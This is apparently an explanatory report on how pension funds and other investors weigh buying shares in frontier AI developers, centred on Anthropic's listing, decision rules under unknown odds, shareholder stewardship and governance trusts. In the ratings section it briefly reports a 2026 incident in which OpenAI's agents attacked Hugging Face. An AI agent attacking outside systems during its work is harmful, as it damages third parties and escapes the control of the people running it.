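Ellsberg described an urn holding 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can win $100 by betting on the colour of the next ball. Most people choose red when offered a choice between red and black. They know that 30 balls are red, while the number of black ones could be anything from none to 60.

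Ellsberg then offered two other bets. One pays if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls will win.

No single estimate of the number of black balls can explain both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black should think there are fewer than 30 black balls. Someone who prefers betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow should think there are more than 30, since yellow wins in both bets. People who make both choices are avoiding the bets whose odds they do not know, which is different from believing the odds are bad.

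Ellsberg put these questions to colleagues informally and reported that Savage himself made choices that violated his own theory. Colin Camerer and Martin Weber reviewed later controlled experiments in 1992 and found the same pattern. But in 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that the dislike of unknown odds mostly disappeared when people valued a bet without a clearer one to compare it with. Funds nearly always compare a new share with more familiar ones, so the dislike probably affects their decisions, though that does not mean it improves them.

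### Judging by the worst plausible odds

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this dislike into a rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker lists every set of probabilities that she considers plausible. She works out the expected value of each choice under every set, judges the choice by the lowest result, and takes the choice whose lowest result is best. In symbols, the value of a choice f is

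V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is the collection of plausible probabilities, u(f) is how much she values each outcome of the choice, and E_p is the average outcome if the probabilities are p. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, somewhat looser than Savage's, behaves as though following this rule.

The rule fits the choices people usually make with the urn. A bet on black can't win in its worst case, when there are no black balls, while a bet on red has a one-in-three chance whatever the mix. A bet on red or yellow has only a one-in-three chance in its worst case, when there are no yellow balls, while a bet on black or yellow always has a two-in-three chance.

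Suppose a share costs $100 and over the next year will either gain 20% or lose everything. The investor believes that the chance of losing everything, p, is between 2% and 20%. The expected return is (1 − p) × 20% − p × 100%.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected return at $100 | Price at which the expected return is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6% | $117.60 |
| 11% (the midpoint) | 6.8% | $106.80 |
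| 20% | −4% | $96.00 |

Two investors who have the same information and agree on the range can still make opposite decisions. One uses the midpoint, expects to earn 6.8% and buys. The other uses the worst case, 20%, expects to lose 4% and refuses.

Leaving aside interest on her cash, the worst-case investor would buy the share only below $96. She would not bet against it at $100 either. To do that, she would borrow a share, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. The worst case for that bet is a 2% chance of collapse, so she would make it only above $117.60. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that investors who follow rules like this one have a range of prices at which they do nothing, so staying out can be a reasoned response to unknown odds.

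The rule spares the worst-case investor from choosing a single probability, but its weakness is that her decision depends on the upper limit she chooses for the range. In this example, she buys as long as the highest plausible chance of loss is below one in six. With a range of 2% to 16%, her worst case is an expected gain of 0.8% and she buys, while with 2% to 20% she refuses. No record shows whether 16% or 20% is the right upper limit for a frontier developer.

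The rule is also very cautious. Leonid Hurwicz suggested in the early 1950s that people might weigh the best and worst cases together. An investor who did that here would buy unless she gave the worst case more than about 81% of the weight.

Human extinction would make every investment equally worthless, so it does not strengthen the worst-case argument against investing in a developer. That argument depends on outcomes that would hurt the developer more than the investor's other holdings, such as a ruinous lawsuit or a government order to withdraw its models. An investor who refuses because of extinction is making a moral argument, or assuming that her money would make extinction more likely.

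### What waiting is worth, and what it costs

Waiting can be the better choice even for an investor who is willing to average over possible outcomes. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied projects, such as building a factory, whose cost the investor can never recover. They found that under quite ordinary assumptions it could be best to wait until the project was worth twice its cost.

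Suppose the averaging investor thinks that a 2% and a 20% chance of collapse are equally likely, and that a reliable inquiry will soon settle which is right. If she buys the $100 share now, she expects a profit of $6.80. If she waits, she buys only if the inquiry finds that the chance is 2%, in which case she expects to make $17.60, and otherwise keeps her money. Her expected profit from waiting is therefore $8.80, which is $2 more than from buying now.

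Waiting is worth that much only if the price stays the same. Other investors will hear the good news too, and if they push the price above $104 before she buys, she would have done better to buy at the start. At $117.60 she would make no profit. The inquiry also has to be accurate enough to change her decision. If it were right only four times out of five, she would still expect to make about 30 cents a share after bad news, so she would buy either way and gain nothing by waiting.

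Waiting is therefore most useful for questions that someone is likely to answer. The day before CNA reported Levine's letter, prosecutors from eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed risks and lacked adequate safeguards. That case could show investors how a developer handles warnings and how large its legal bills might be. Quarterly accounts will show whether Anthropic can pay for its computing. Neither will do much to narrow the range of estimates for an unprecedented catastrophe, and investors waiting for that may never be able to judge the risk.

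The argument for waiting is stronger for a stake in a private company, which can be hard to sell for years, than for a listed share, which its owner can usually sell in seconds. Listed shares lose much of that advantage if the danger is a sudden accident, because the price would drop before most owners could sell.

Funds that waited while Anthropic was private missed large gains. The company's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, though some of the increase was new money from investors. Over those months, investors got plenty of evidence about sales but very little about the chance of a catastrophe.

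Investors have often done better by waiting to buy newly listed shares. Finance professor Jay Ritter studied 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the close of the first trading day earned about 34% on average over the next three years, against about 62% from similar companies that were already listed. Alon Brav and Paul Gompers later traced much of this kind of underperformance to small companies without venture backing, so Ritter's result is a poor guide to Anthropic.

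In Anthropic's first two weeks of trading, an investor who had faced the same decision as PFA and turned down the shares at the offer price could have bought them for 11% less at their November low. By December 4, they cost 52% more than the offer price. Missing that rise made little difference to the overall results of a fund that would have bought as small a stake as Swedbank's funds did.

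## The case for owning shares and pressing for safeguards

New York City's pension funds were set to own more of Anthropic through the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, even as Mark Levine asked the company to postpone its listing, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic is also due to join the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, and funds that track that index could buy billions of dollars of its shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO delivers tax jackpot*.

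A fund that owns shares can vote, question directors and put proposals to other shareholders, which investors call stewardship. Supporters think a large fund will be invested in frontier AI whatever it decides about one company, so it should use these rights to make developers safer.

### Why large funds say they cannot stay out

Other officials have made the same point about OpenAI and SpaceX. In May 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. They said state pensions would likely be "forced buyers" of OpenAI after it lists, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely because they were worried about chief executive Sam Altman's personal investments in companies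 that do business with OpenAI. The Oregon State Treasury said the state's teachers, firefighters and nurses would own SpaceX through index funds, with less say in how the company is run.

Funds are not strictly forced to own AI developers' shares, because they choose to track an index and can leave a company out, as AkademikerPension did with SpaceX. But most large funds won't leave out every developer and its main suppliers, because they would then no longer match the market.

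A fund that owns shares in every listed company also has a reason to care about safety that an investor in a single developer lacks. Suppose the fund owns 0.5% of each company. A developer could release a model early, adding $20 billion to its own value but causing expected losses of $50 billion at other listed companies, perhaps through cyberattacks. The fund would gain $100 million on the developer and lose an expected $250 million on the rest, so it would not want the early release, though someone who owned only the developer would.

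The fund has to pay for its own campaign, though, and gets only 0.5% of the benefit. A campaign that costs $1 million is worthwhile only if the fund expects it to save listed companies at least $200 million. That is a small sum next to the losses people fear from AI, but the fund has to believe that its own letters and votes will prevent that much.

### The letters to SpaceX

The joint letter that Levine, Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost sent to SpaceX in May 2026 is an example of owners acting together before a listing. They asked for one vote per share, or else a time limit on the shares that carried extra votes. They also asked for a mostly independent board, a separate chair and chief executive, and an independent committee to review deals with Elon Musk's other companies, according to the NYC Comptroller. Finally, they asked SpaceX to drop its plan to make shareholders take their claims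 to private arbitration.

They wanted the time limit to be seven years, the Miami Herald reported. xAI came up as a possible conflict of interest because SpaceX had bought it in February, before there were public shareholders or an independent committee to review the deal. None of the reforms they requested addressed the safety of xAI's models.

SpaceX filed an amended prospectus on June 3, almost three weeks later, with most of the disputed terms still in it. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other asset owners, described them on June 9 in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Shares in Musk's class had ten votes each, and the class would elect 51% of the directors as long as any of its shares existed. There was still no time limit, and Musk would still be chair and chief executive. Thirteen state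 financial officers supported the Council's letter, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026).

The Council also raised a problem with SpaceX's plan to let some insiders sell soon after its second-quarter results, instead of waiting the usual 180 days. American law lets investors sue over a seriously misleading prospectus, but only if they can trace their shares to the offering. Once the insiders' shares mixed with the new ones, tracing would be practically impossible. If a developer misdescribed its safeguards in a prospectus, later buyers might have no claim under that law.

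SpaceX had little reason to give way, because investors had ordered many times as many shares as were on offer and a fund that refused on principle would have left more for others. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) described banks and investors as having little choice but to go along with both companies.

### The six state officials' letter to Anthropic

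In November 2026, six American state financial officers, who look after public money, wrote to Anthropic with questions about safety, shareholder voice and delay. Unlike the reforms sought from SpaceX, their questions dealt directly with the possibility that a developer might need to slow down.

They asked Anthropic for sensitivity analyses of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption in a forecast and calculates the effect on the rest. Anthropic could do this without knowing how likely a disaster is, and the results would show whether it could afford to keep a promise to pause. This is a reasonable request from a shareholder, since Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases due within a year.

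Sharma (2026) suggested a similar test in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anthropic's filing shows who can pause a release, and Sharma thinks investors should find out whether those people would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. An investor could ask who decided to hold back a release the last time it happened, what it cost, and whether anyone was paid less as a result.

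The six officials also wanted a time limit on the founders' votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a single share, however many shares the company issues. According to The Business Times, the arrangement has no fixed end date. It ends only if a large majority of the founders agree, or if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a 450-day transition then passes.

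Giving other shareholders more power might not make Anthropic safer. Founders who can't be outvoted can refuse a profitable but dangerous release, or go ahead with one over everyone else's objections. Which is more likely depends on whether the founders or the other shareholders care more about caution, and most of the reasons buyers gave for wanting Anthropic's shares were commercial. A time limit on the founders' voting control would protect investors against bad management, but it's weaker as a safety measure unless the shareholders who gain votes would use them to slow the company down.

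Anthropic's contact with Levine in October is the clearest sign that a developer responded to any of these letters. 24/7 Wall St. reported no outcome at the time.

### What an owner can do

An investor has the most influence before it invests. In a private funding round, it can question managers and refuse to invest until it gets answers. It can also ask for a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor extra rights, such as regular reports on safety incidents. A pension fund that invests through a venture firm can ask the firm for a side letter too, although the firm can only pass on what the developer tells it.

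Buyers in a public offering all get the same terms. Once a company is listed, American rules generally stop it from giving important information to favoured investors without publishing it. In a private meeting, investors can therefore judge how seriously managers take a question, but the managers shouldn't reveal unpublished test results.

Shareholders can vote against directors. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because much larger funds voted for its candidates. That could not happen at a company whose founders hold most of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors keeps a list of directors who approved unequal voting rights before their company went public, so that its members can consider voting against them there and at other companies.

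A shareholder can also submit a proposal for a vote, which is usually advisory. Under SEC rules, someone with at least $25,000 of shares must have held them for a year, and someone with $2,000 must have held them for three years. Most people who bought Anthropic shares in the offering therefore can't submit a proposal before November 2027.

The rules are becoming less favorable to shareholder proposals. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that for that proxy season they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. In *Joint Letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins*, Steiner, Frerichs and colleagues (2025), mainly state treasurers and comptrollers, urged the agency to reaffirm its role in protecting shareholder rights. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, SpaceX, which moved its legal home to Texas, adopted terms that require anyone making a proposal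 to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders would also need to own 3% of it, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price, or close to a tenth of everything CalPERS manages.

Many funds hold shares in too many companies to study each vote closely. Illinois voted on 30,322 proposals at 3,313 meetings in its 2025 financial year, according to the Illinois State Treasurer's *2025 Sustainability Annual Report* (2025). At ten minutes each, that would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Funds therefore rely on standing policies and paid advice, which work for familiar questions, such as whether a board is independent, but less well for judging whether a model is safe to release.

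Joint letters spread the cost and represent more money, but public investors disagree about engagement. In July 2025, 26 state financial officers told asset managers that their engagement with companies "should be minimal to begin with" and that they should concentrate on beneficiaries' financial interests (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty*, 2025). A manager who wants business from both these officers and investors who favor engagement has a good reason to keep quiet, which matters because managers cast many of the votes.

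### How shareholders have voted on AI

Some shareholder proposals on AI have won substantial support without passing. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft backed a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A year later, about 36% backed one on how the company obtains data to train its models. Proposals for more disclosure about the use of AI won about 37.5% at Apple and 43% at Netflix in 2024. These votes were about misinformation, data and the treatment of workers, so they are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on a proposal to delay a dangerous model.

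The same percentage of votes for a shareholder proposal means different things at different companies. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so outside shareholders can pass a proposal. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the two founders hold a little over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta and casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals there failed in May 2026, according to The Business Times. A proposal he opposes would lose by about 61 to 39 even if every other shareholder supported it. One that gets 20% of the total has the support of just over half the votes he does not control.

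A losing vote may still influence managers, since a company that ignores a third of its independent shareholders can expect trouble when it next needs their support. This risk is greater for Microsoft than for Meta. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% puts outside shareholders in a position closer to that of Meta's outside shareholders.

### Expectations and ratings

Some investors publish their expectations so that they don't have to start afresh with each company. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, did this for AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how they use it and able to explain it, and managers to identify and control the risks. The fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so companies have reason to listen.

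These expectations apply to banks and retailers that use AI as well as to companies that build it. A developer could meet all of them and still release a model too early, because they don't specify how dangerous a model has to be before a board should block its release.

Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, added AI to its American guidelines for 2025. It said it would generally not base its voting advice on a company's oversight of AI unless there had been a serious incident. If poor oversight had seriously harmed shareholders, it might recommend voting against the directors responsible. This policy suits risks that start small and give a board time to learn, but it gives no warning of a first large accident.

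Ratings firms try to compare developers earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), by Morningstar's Sustainalytics, draws on a 2026 US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its flagship model, Fable 5, within days of launch, and a security incident the same year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It compares the two developers on political and societal stewardship, integrity, risk and safety, accountability, transparency, and environmental stewardship. It also suggests watching whether business customers adopt a product and stay with it, as a way to spot regulatory and governance trouble before it affects revenue.

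Customer behaviour is easy to measure, but it mostly shows whether customers are worried. They may leave a fairly safe model after a government order and stay with a dangerous one that works well.

### Can markets reward safer developers?

Ratings and due diligence are meant to make AI companies safer as well as to help individual funds. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors could together push AI companies towards safer conduct. Insurers can charge risky companies more, auditors can check companies' claims, and customers can make safety a condition of buying. Investors can question companies before investing and favour those that manage risk well. The paper doesn't claim that markets would be enough without regulation.

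They express the investor's part as a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ measures how much she dislikes uncertainty. If two developers have the same expected return, she will pay more for the one whose possible returns vary less, so a company that reduces its risks can raise money on better terms.

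This only works if she can tell the two apart. Suppose a careless developer has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 60. A careful one spends 4 on safeguards, which lowers its expected value to 96 and its standard deviation to 40. With λ at 0.5, the results are:

| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investors can see the difference in risk | 70 | 76 |
| Investors assume a standard deviation of 50 for both | 75 | 71 |

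Safeguards add 6 to the careful developer's relative value when investors can see the difference. If investors see only the cost, the careful developer is worth 4 less, and pressure from investors could make developers less safe.

Tomei and colleagues recognize that investors who lack information may become too cautious or not cautious enough, and they want developers to publish standard disclosures so that outsiders can compare developers. With their illustrative values, an information gap of one unit raises λ by about 65% or lowers it by about 39%. The careless developer would then be worth about 51 or about 82, with no change in its safety. They also think λ falls during periods of hype, which would make investors least careful when developers are raising the most money.

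Like the buyers' price calculations, the formula includes only the investor's own gains and losses unless someone adds a term for harm to other people. Without that term, a small chance of catastrophe barely changes the result.

Tomei and colleagues' example of investor pressure is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion and took $105 billion off its market value. They credit investors with pushing BP to disclose more about its risks and to spend $5 billion a year on moving towards renewable energy. But investors reacted after the accident, when the damage was plain, and renewable energy does not make drilling safer. Investor pressure later worked against the move to renewables. In February 2025, BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year while the activist investor Elliott was pressing it to improve its returns.

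### Telling safer developers from less safe ones

Outsiders can observe some differences between developers, such as whether a company has published rules for when it will hold back a model, gives independent testers access before release, and reports incidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on questions like these in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, so their grades differed most on the ordinary parts of safety.

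These grades measure what companies do and publish, and nobody has shown that they predict accidents. Raters also don't reliably agree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six firms' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records and found an average correlation of 0.54. Credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at above 0.9, and those agencies can check their grades against a long record of defaults.

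Disclosure can also make an honest company look bad. A developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that hardly looks. If investors judge companies by the number of incidents, the more careful developer has a reason to search less. Test results can also make a company look safer than it is. Tomei and colleagues cite research listing 43 questionable practices that can exaggerate what AI systems can do, and a company could probably present safety results just as selectively.

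Outside testers would deal with much of this if they ran the same tests on every developer and published all the results, good or bad. Tomei and colleagues name METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as an early example of this kind of auditor. Investors would still have to understand the results and be willing to walk away, though Tomei and colleagues quote a description of due diligence as meant "to make the buyer comfortable enough to go through with the deal".

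For now, investors can judge a developer's rules and the people who apply them better than they can judge its models. The six officials' questions about delay are therefore more useful than a general request for safer AI, because shareholders could check the answers against the company's accounts. Sharma's question is harder to answer from documents. The best evidence would be how Anthropic acts when it doubts the safety of a finished model and is about to miss a revenue target.

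## The case for funding with limited investor control

Shareholders can use their votes to press a developer for safeguards, but they could use the same votes to rush a release. Some investors therefore accept shares with few or no rights and leave the final say on safety to founders, trustees or a charity. They still want to make money, but they think a developer will be more careful if its shareholders cannot vote the cautious people out.

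### Why an investor might give up control

Because shareholders' losses are limited, they may accept more risk than is good for everyone else. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion can release a finished model now or test it for six more months. Releasing it now would add $30 billion to the company's value, but also some chance of an accident that wipes out the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders gain on average as long as that chance is below 2%, because 2% of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. When everyone's losses are counted, the early release is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.26%. A board that cares only about shareholders would therefore accept nearly eight times as much risk as one that cares about everybody.

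According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), founders who give control to people not chosen by investors believe that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors will not do so, and that people who answer only to themselves can represent society. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, call such people mission guardians.

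The belief that guardians can speak for society is the most doubtful. A company can reward managers for profit by paying them in shares, but nobody can measure how much good a guardian has done, so no bonus will keep guardians working for society. Guardians also don't know the odds any better than anyone else, though they don't get richer by approving a risk.

In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the commentator itbb considered five things that might make Anthropic hold back its next training run: its own safety policy, its customers, its computing suppliers, its public shareholders and its trust. Of these, itbb thought only the trust might still do so.

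### How control of Anthropic works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Fried and Reiter point out that neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should strike this balance when the three conflict. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety openly and repeatedly, but the law doesn't require it.

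Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People hurt by an accident can't sue on this ground if they own no shares.

Because the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters who chooses them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

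The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and any four of them can decide how it votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote, so the founders effectively choose the other three directors, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company, but they cast just over half of the votes.

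NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and most other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% in total | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
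| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Employees get Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi.

Until Anthropic listed, a supermajority of its investors could dissolve the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried called this a "kill switch" and said it made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared dismissal would not go too far.

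Dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven founders as well as a majority of shareholders with voting rights, NPR reported. Outside investors can no longer do it alone, and any one founder can block it. If Fried is right that the old rule protected investors, they gave up much of that protection when the company went public.

Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then replace only some directors in any one year. The Trust would keep its seats, so it would probably gain the most power when the founders leave.

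### If the trustees and the founders disagreed

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it, and the trustees want three more months of tests.

The Trust can't order a delay or dismiss Amodei. It has to work through its four directors, who could outvote the other three to hold the model back, or replace Amodei if he refused. If the four sided with the founders, the trustees could remove them and elect others, though the model might already be released by then. If only one of the four changed sides, the founders would win four votes to three, and thezvi describes one of the Trust's seats as less straightforward than the rest.

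The founders could respond by trying to dissolve the Trust. All seven would have to agree, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to arrange a shareholder vote. By the time they succeeded, a three-month delay might be nearly over, but a year-long one would not. They could also threaten to leave and take the researchers with them, which would need no vote.

Now suppose the founders doubt the model and the Trust's directors want to sell it. Amodei runs the company, so he can keep testing. To overrule him, the directors would have to dismiss him and find a successor willing to release a model that the people who built it considered unsafe. That seems unlikely, so the founders can probably stop a release more easily than the Trust can.

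Both groups depend on what Anthropic's staff tell them. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. They can ask for more tests but can't run any themselves. Ordinary shareholders have no part in this and might learn of the disagreement only after it was over.

### What happened at OpenAI

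OpenAI tried a purer version of the idea. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so its non-profit set up a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's directors ran the subsidiary and had no duty to its investors. They also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap was too high to affect ordinary success. It was meant for a future in which AI earned enormous sums, when the temptation to take risks would be greatest.

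OpenAI told investors it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary, but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes beforehand and had no vote on it, but within days it offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned and Altman returned. One director had told a senior manager that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman, and every director but one stepped down.

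Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors harmed both the investors and their own cause, since Altman stayed while some of the most safety-minded researchers later left. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales in Israel by letting a local licence lapse. After boycotts and lawsuits, and after several American states sold Unilever securities, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

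These stories are good evidence that guardians can lose a fight they start, but weaker evidence of how guardians would handle a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter allow that OpenAI's directors may have had reasons other than safety, and the dispute was about whether they could trust Altman rather than whether to release a particular product. Someone who favours limited control could also draw the opposite lesson from 2023, that the directors had too little staff support and no plan for keeping the company running.

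### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, insisted that it stay in charge. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a compromise that removed the cap and made the business a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director. The Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

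| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders effectively choose three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Investors' power to remove them | None over the Trust's four, unless all seven founders join them in dissolving the Trust | Two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the board in a year |
| What directors weigh on safety | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | The mission alone |
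| Who can halt a release | Management or a board majority | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee |

OpenAI's rules are stricter on safety than Anthropic's. Its charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and doesn't sit on the company's board. The attorneys general can also step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, but no comparable public official oversees Anthropic's Trust.

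But when OpenAI adopted this structure, all but one of the Foundation directors who were meant to check the company were also on its board. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that it was probably not "going to do anything crazy". Fried also thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to list at a good price.

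### Corporate investors

Amazon and Google have put far more into Anthropic than most funds could, but their contracts limit their control. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes and no board seat. After the listing, both companies hold Class N shares, each of which gains an ordinary vote if sold to an unrelated buyer. Amazon, Google or Microsoft therefore can't take over Anthropic by voting, though someone who bought their shares could help outvote other public investors.

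The companies in Anthropic's private placement paid the same price for non-voting shares as the public paid for voting shares. They gave up very little, since the founders' 50.1% of the voting power decides ordinary votes anyway. As suppliers and customers, they also have other ways to make their views known.

Some corporate money arrives in instalments. Amazon has committed as much as $33 billion in total, part of which it pays only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, which has an interest in the subject because it runs a market in private companies' shares. If the milestones are commercial, a long pause for safety could delay the money just when the company most needs it. Fried and Reiter cite research by Gad Weiss, who warns that funders can use staged payments to make a start-up give safety a lower priority. Venture funds that pay in stages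 usually ask for board seats and vetoes as well.

Purchase commitments create a similar pressure. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft came to about $252 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the computing. Commitments this large give a company a strong reason to keep releasing products, even if none of its suppliers has voting rights.

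Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI outside the boardroom. After the 2023 crisis it gained a board observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Under the October 2025 agreement it kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. To judge how independent a developer is, investors should probably read its supply contracts before its voting rules.

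### Funders with a mission

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself, because the foundation would have a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Microsoft later committed more than 400 times as much without getting a board seat.

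The foundation also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. Donors who know a field well enough to judge it often know the people in it, which makes it harder to turn them down.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board a few months later and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. She lost her seat when he returned with the staff's support. A funder can place a careful person on a board but can't ensure that the staff will support that person's decisions.

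Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of Anthropic's earliest backers, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. He led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and had earlier invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He hoped that an investor who worried about AI could steer these companies towards safety. In a 2023 interview with Semafor, he said the strategy had largely failed. He praised Anthropic for taking safety more seriously than its rivals, but doubted that anybody should be building such systems.

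An investor's good intentions do not pass to the next owner of its shares. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder gave money to AI safety causes, bought a stake that came to about 8% of Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the people winding it up sold the shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment. The sale changed little because control of Anthropic did not depend on who held those shares. This is an advantage of giving investors weak rights, since a developer cannot choose who will own its shares in ten years.

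### Would the Trust use its power?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety and neutralise the trustees' control. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though some surely have far more than others. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10%, their holdings would fall in value by about $23 billion.

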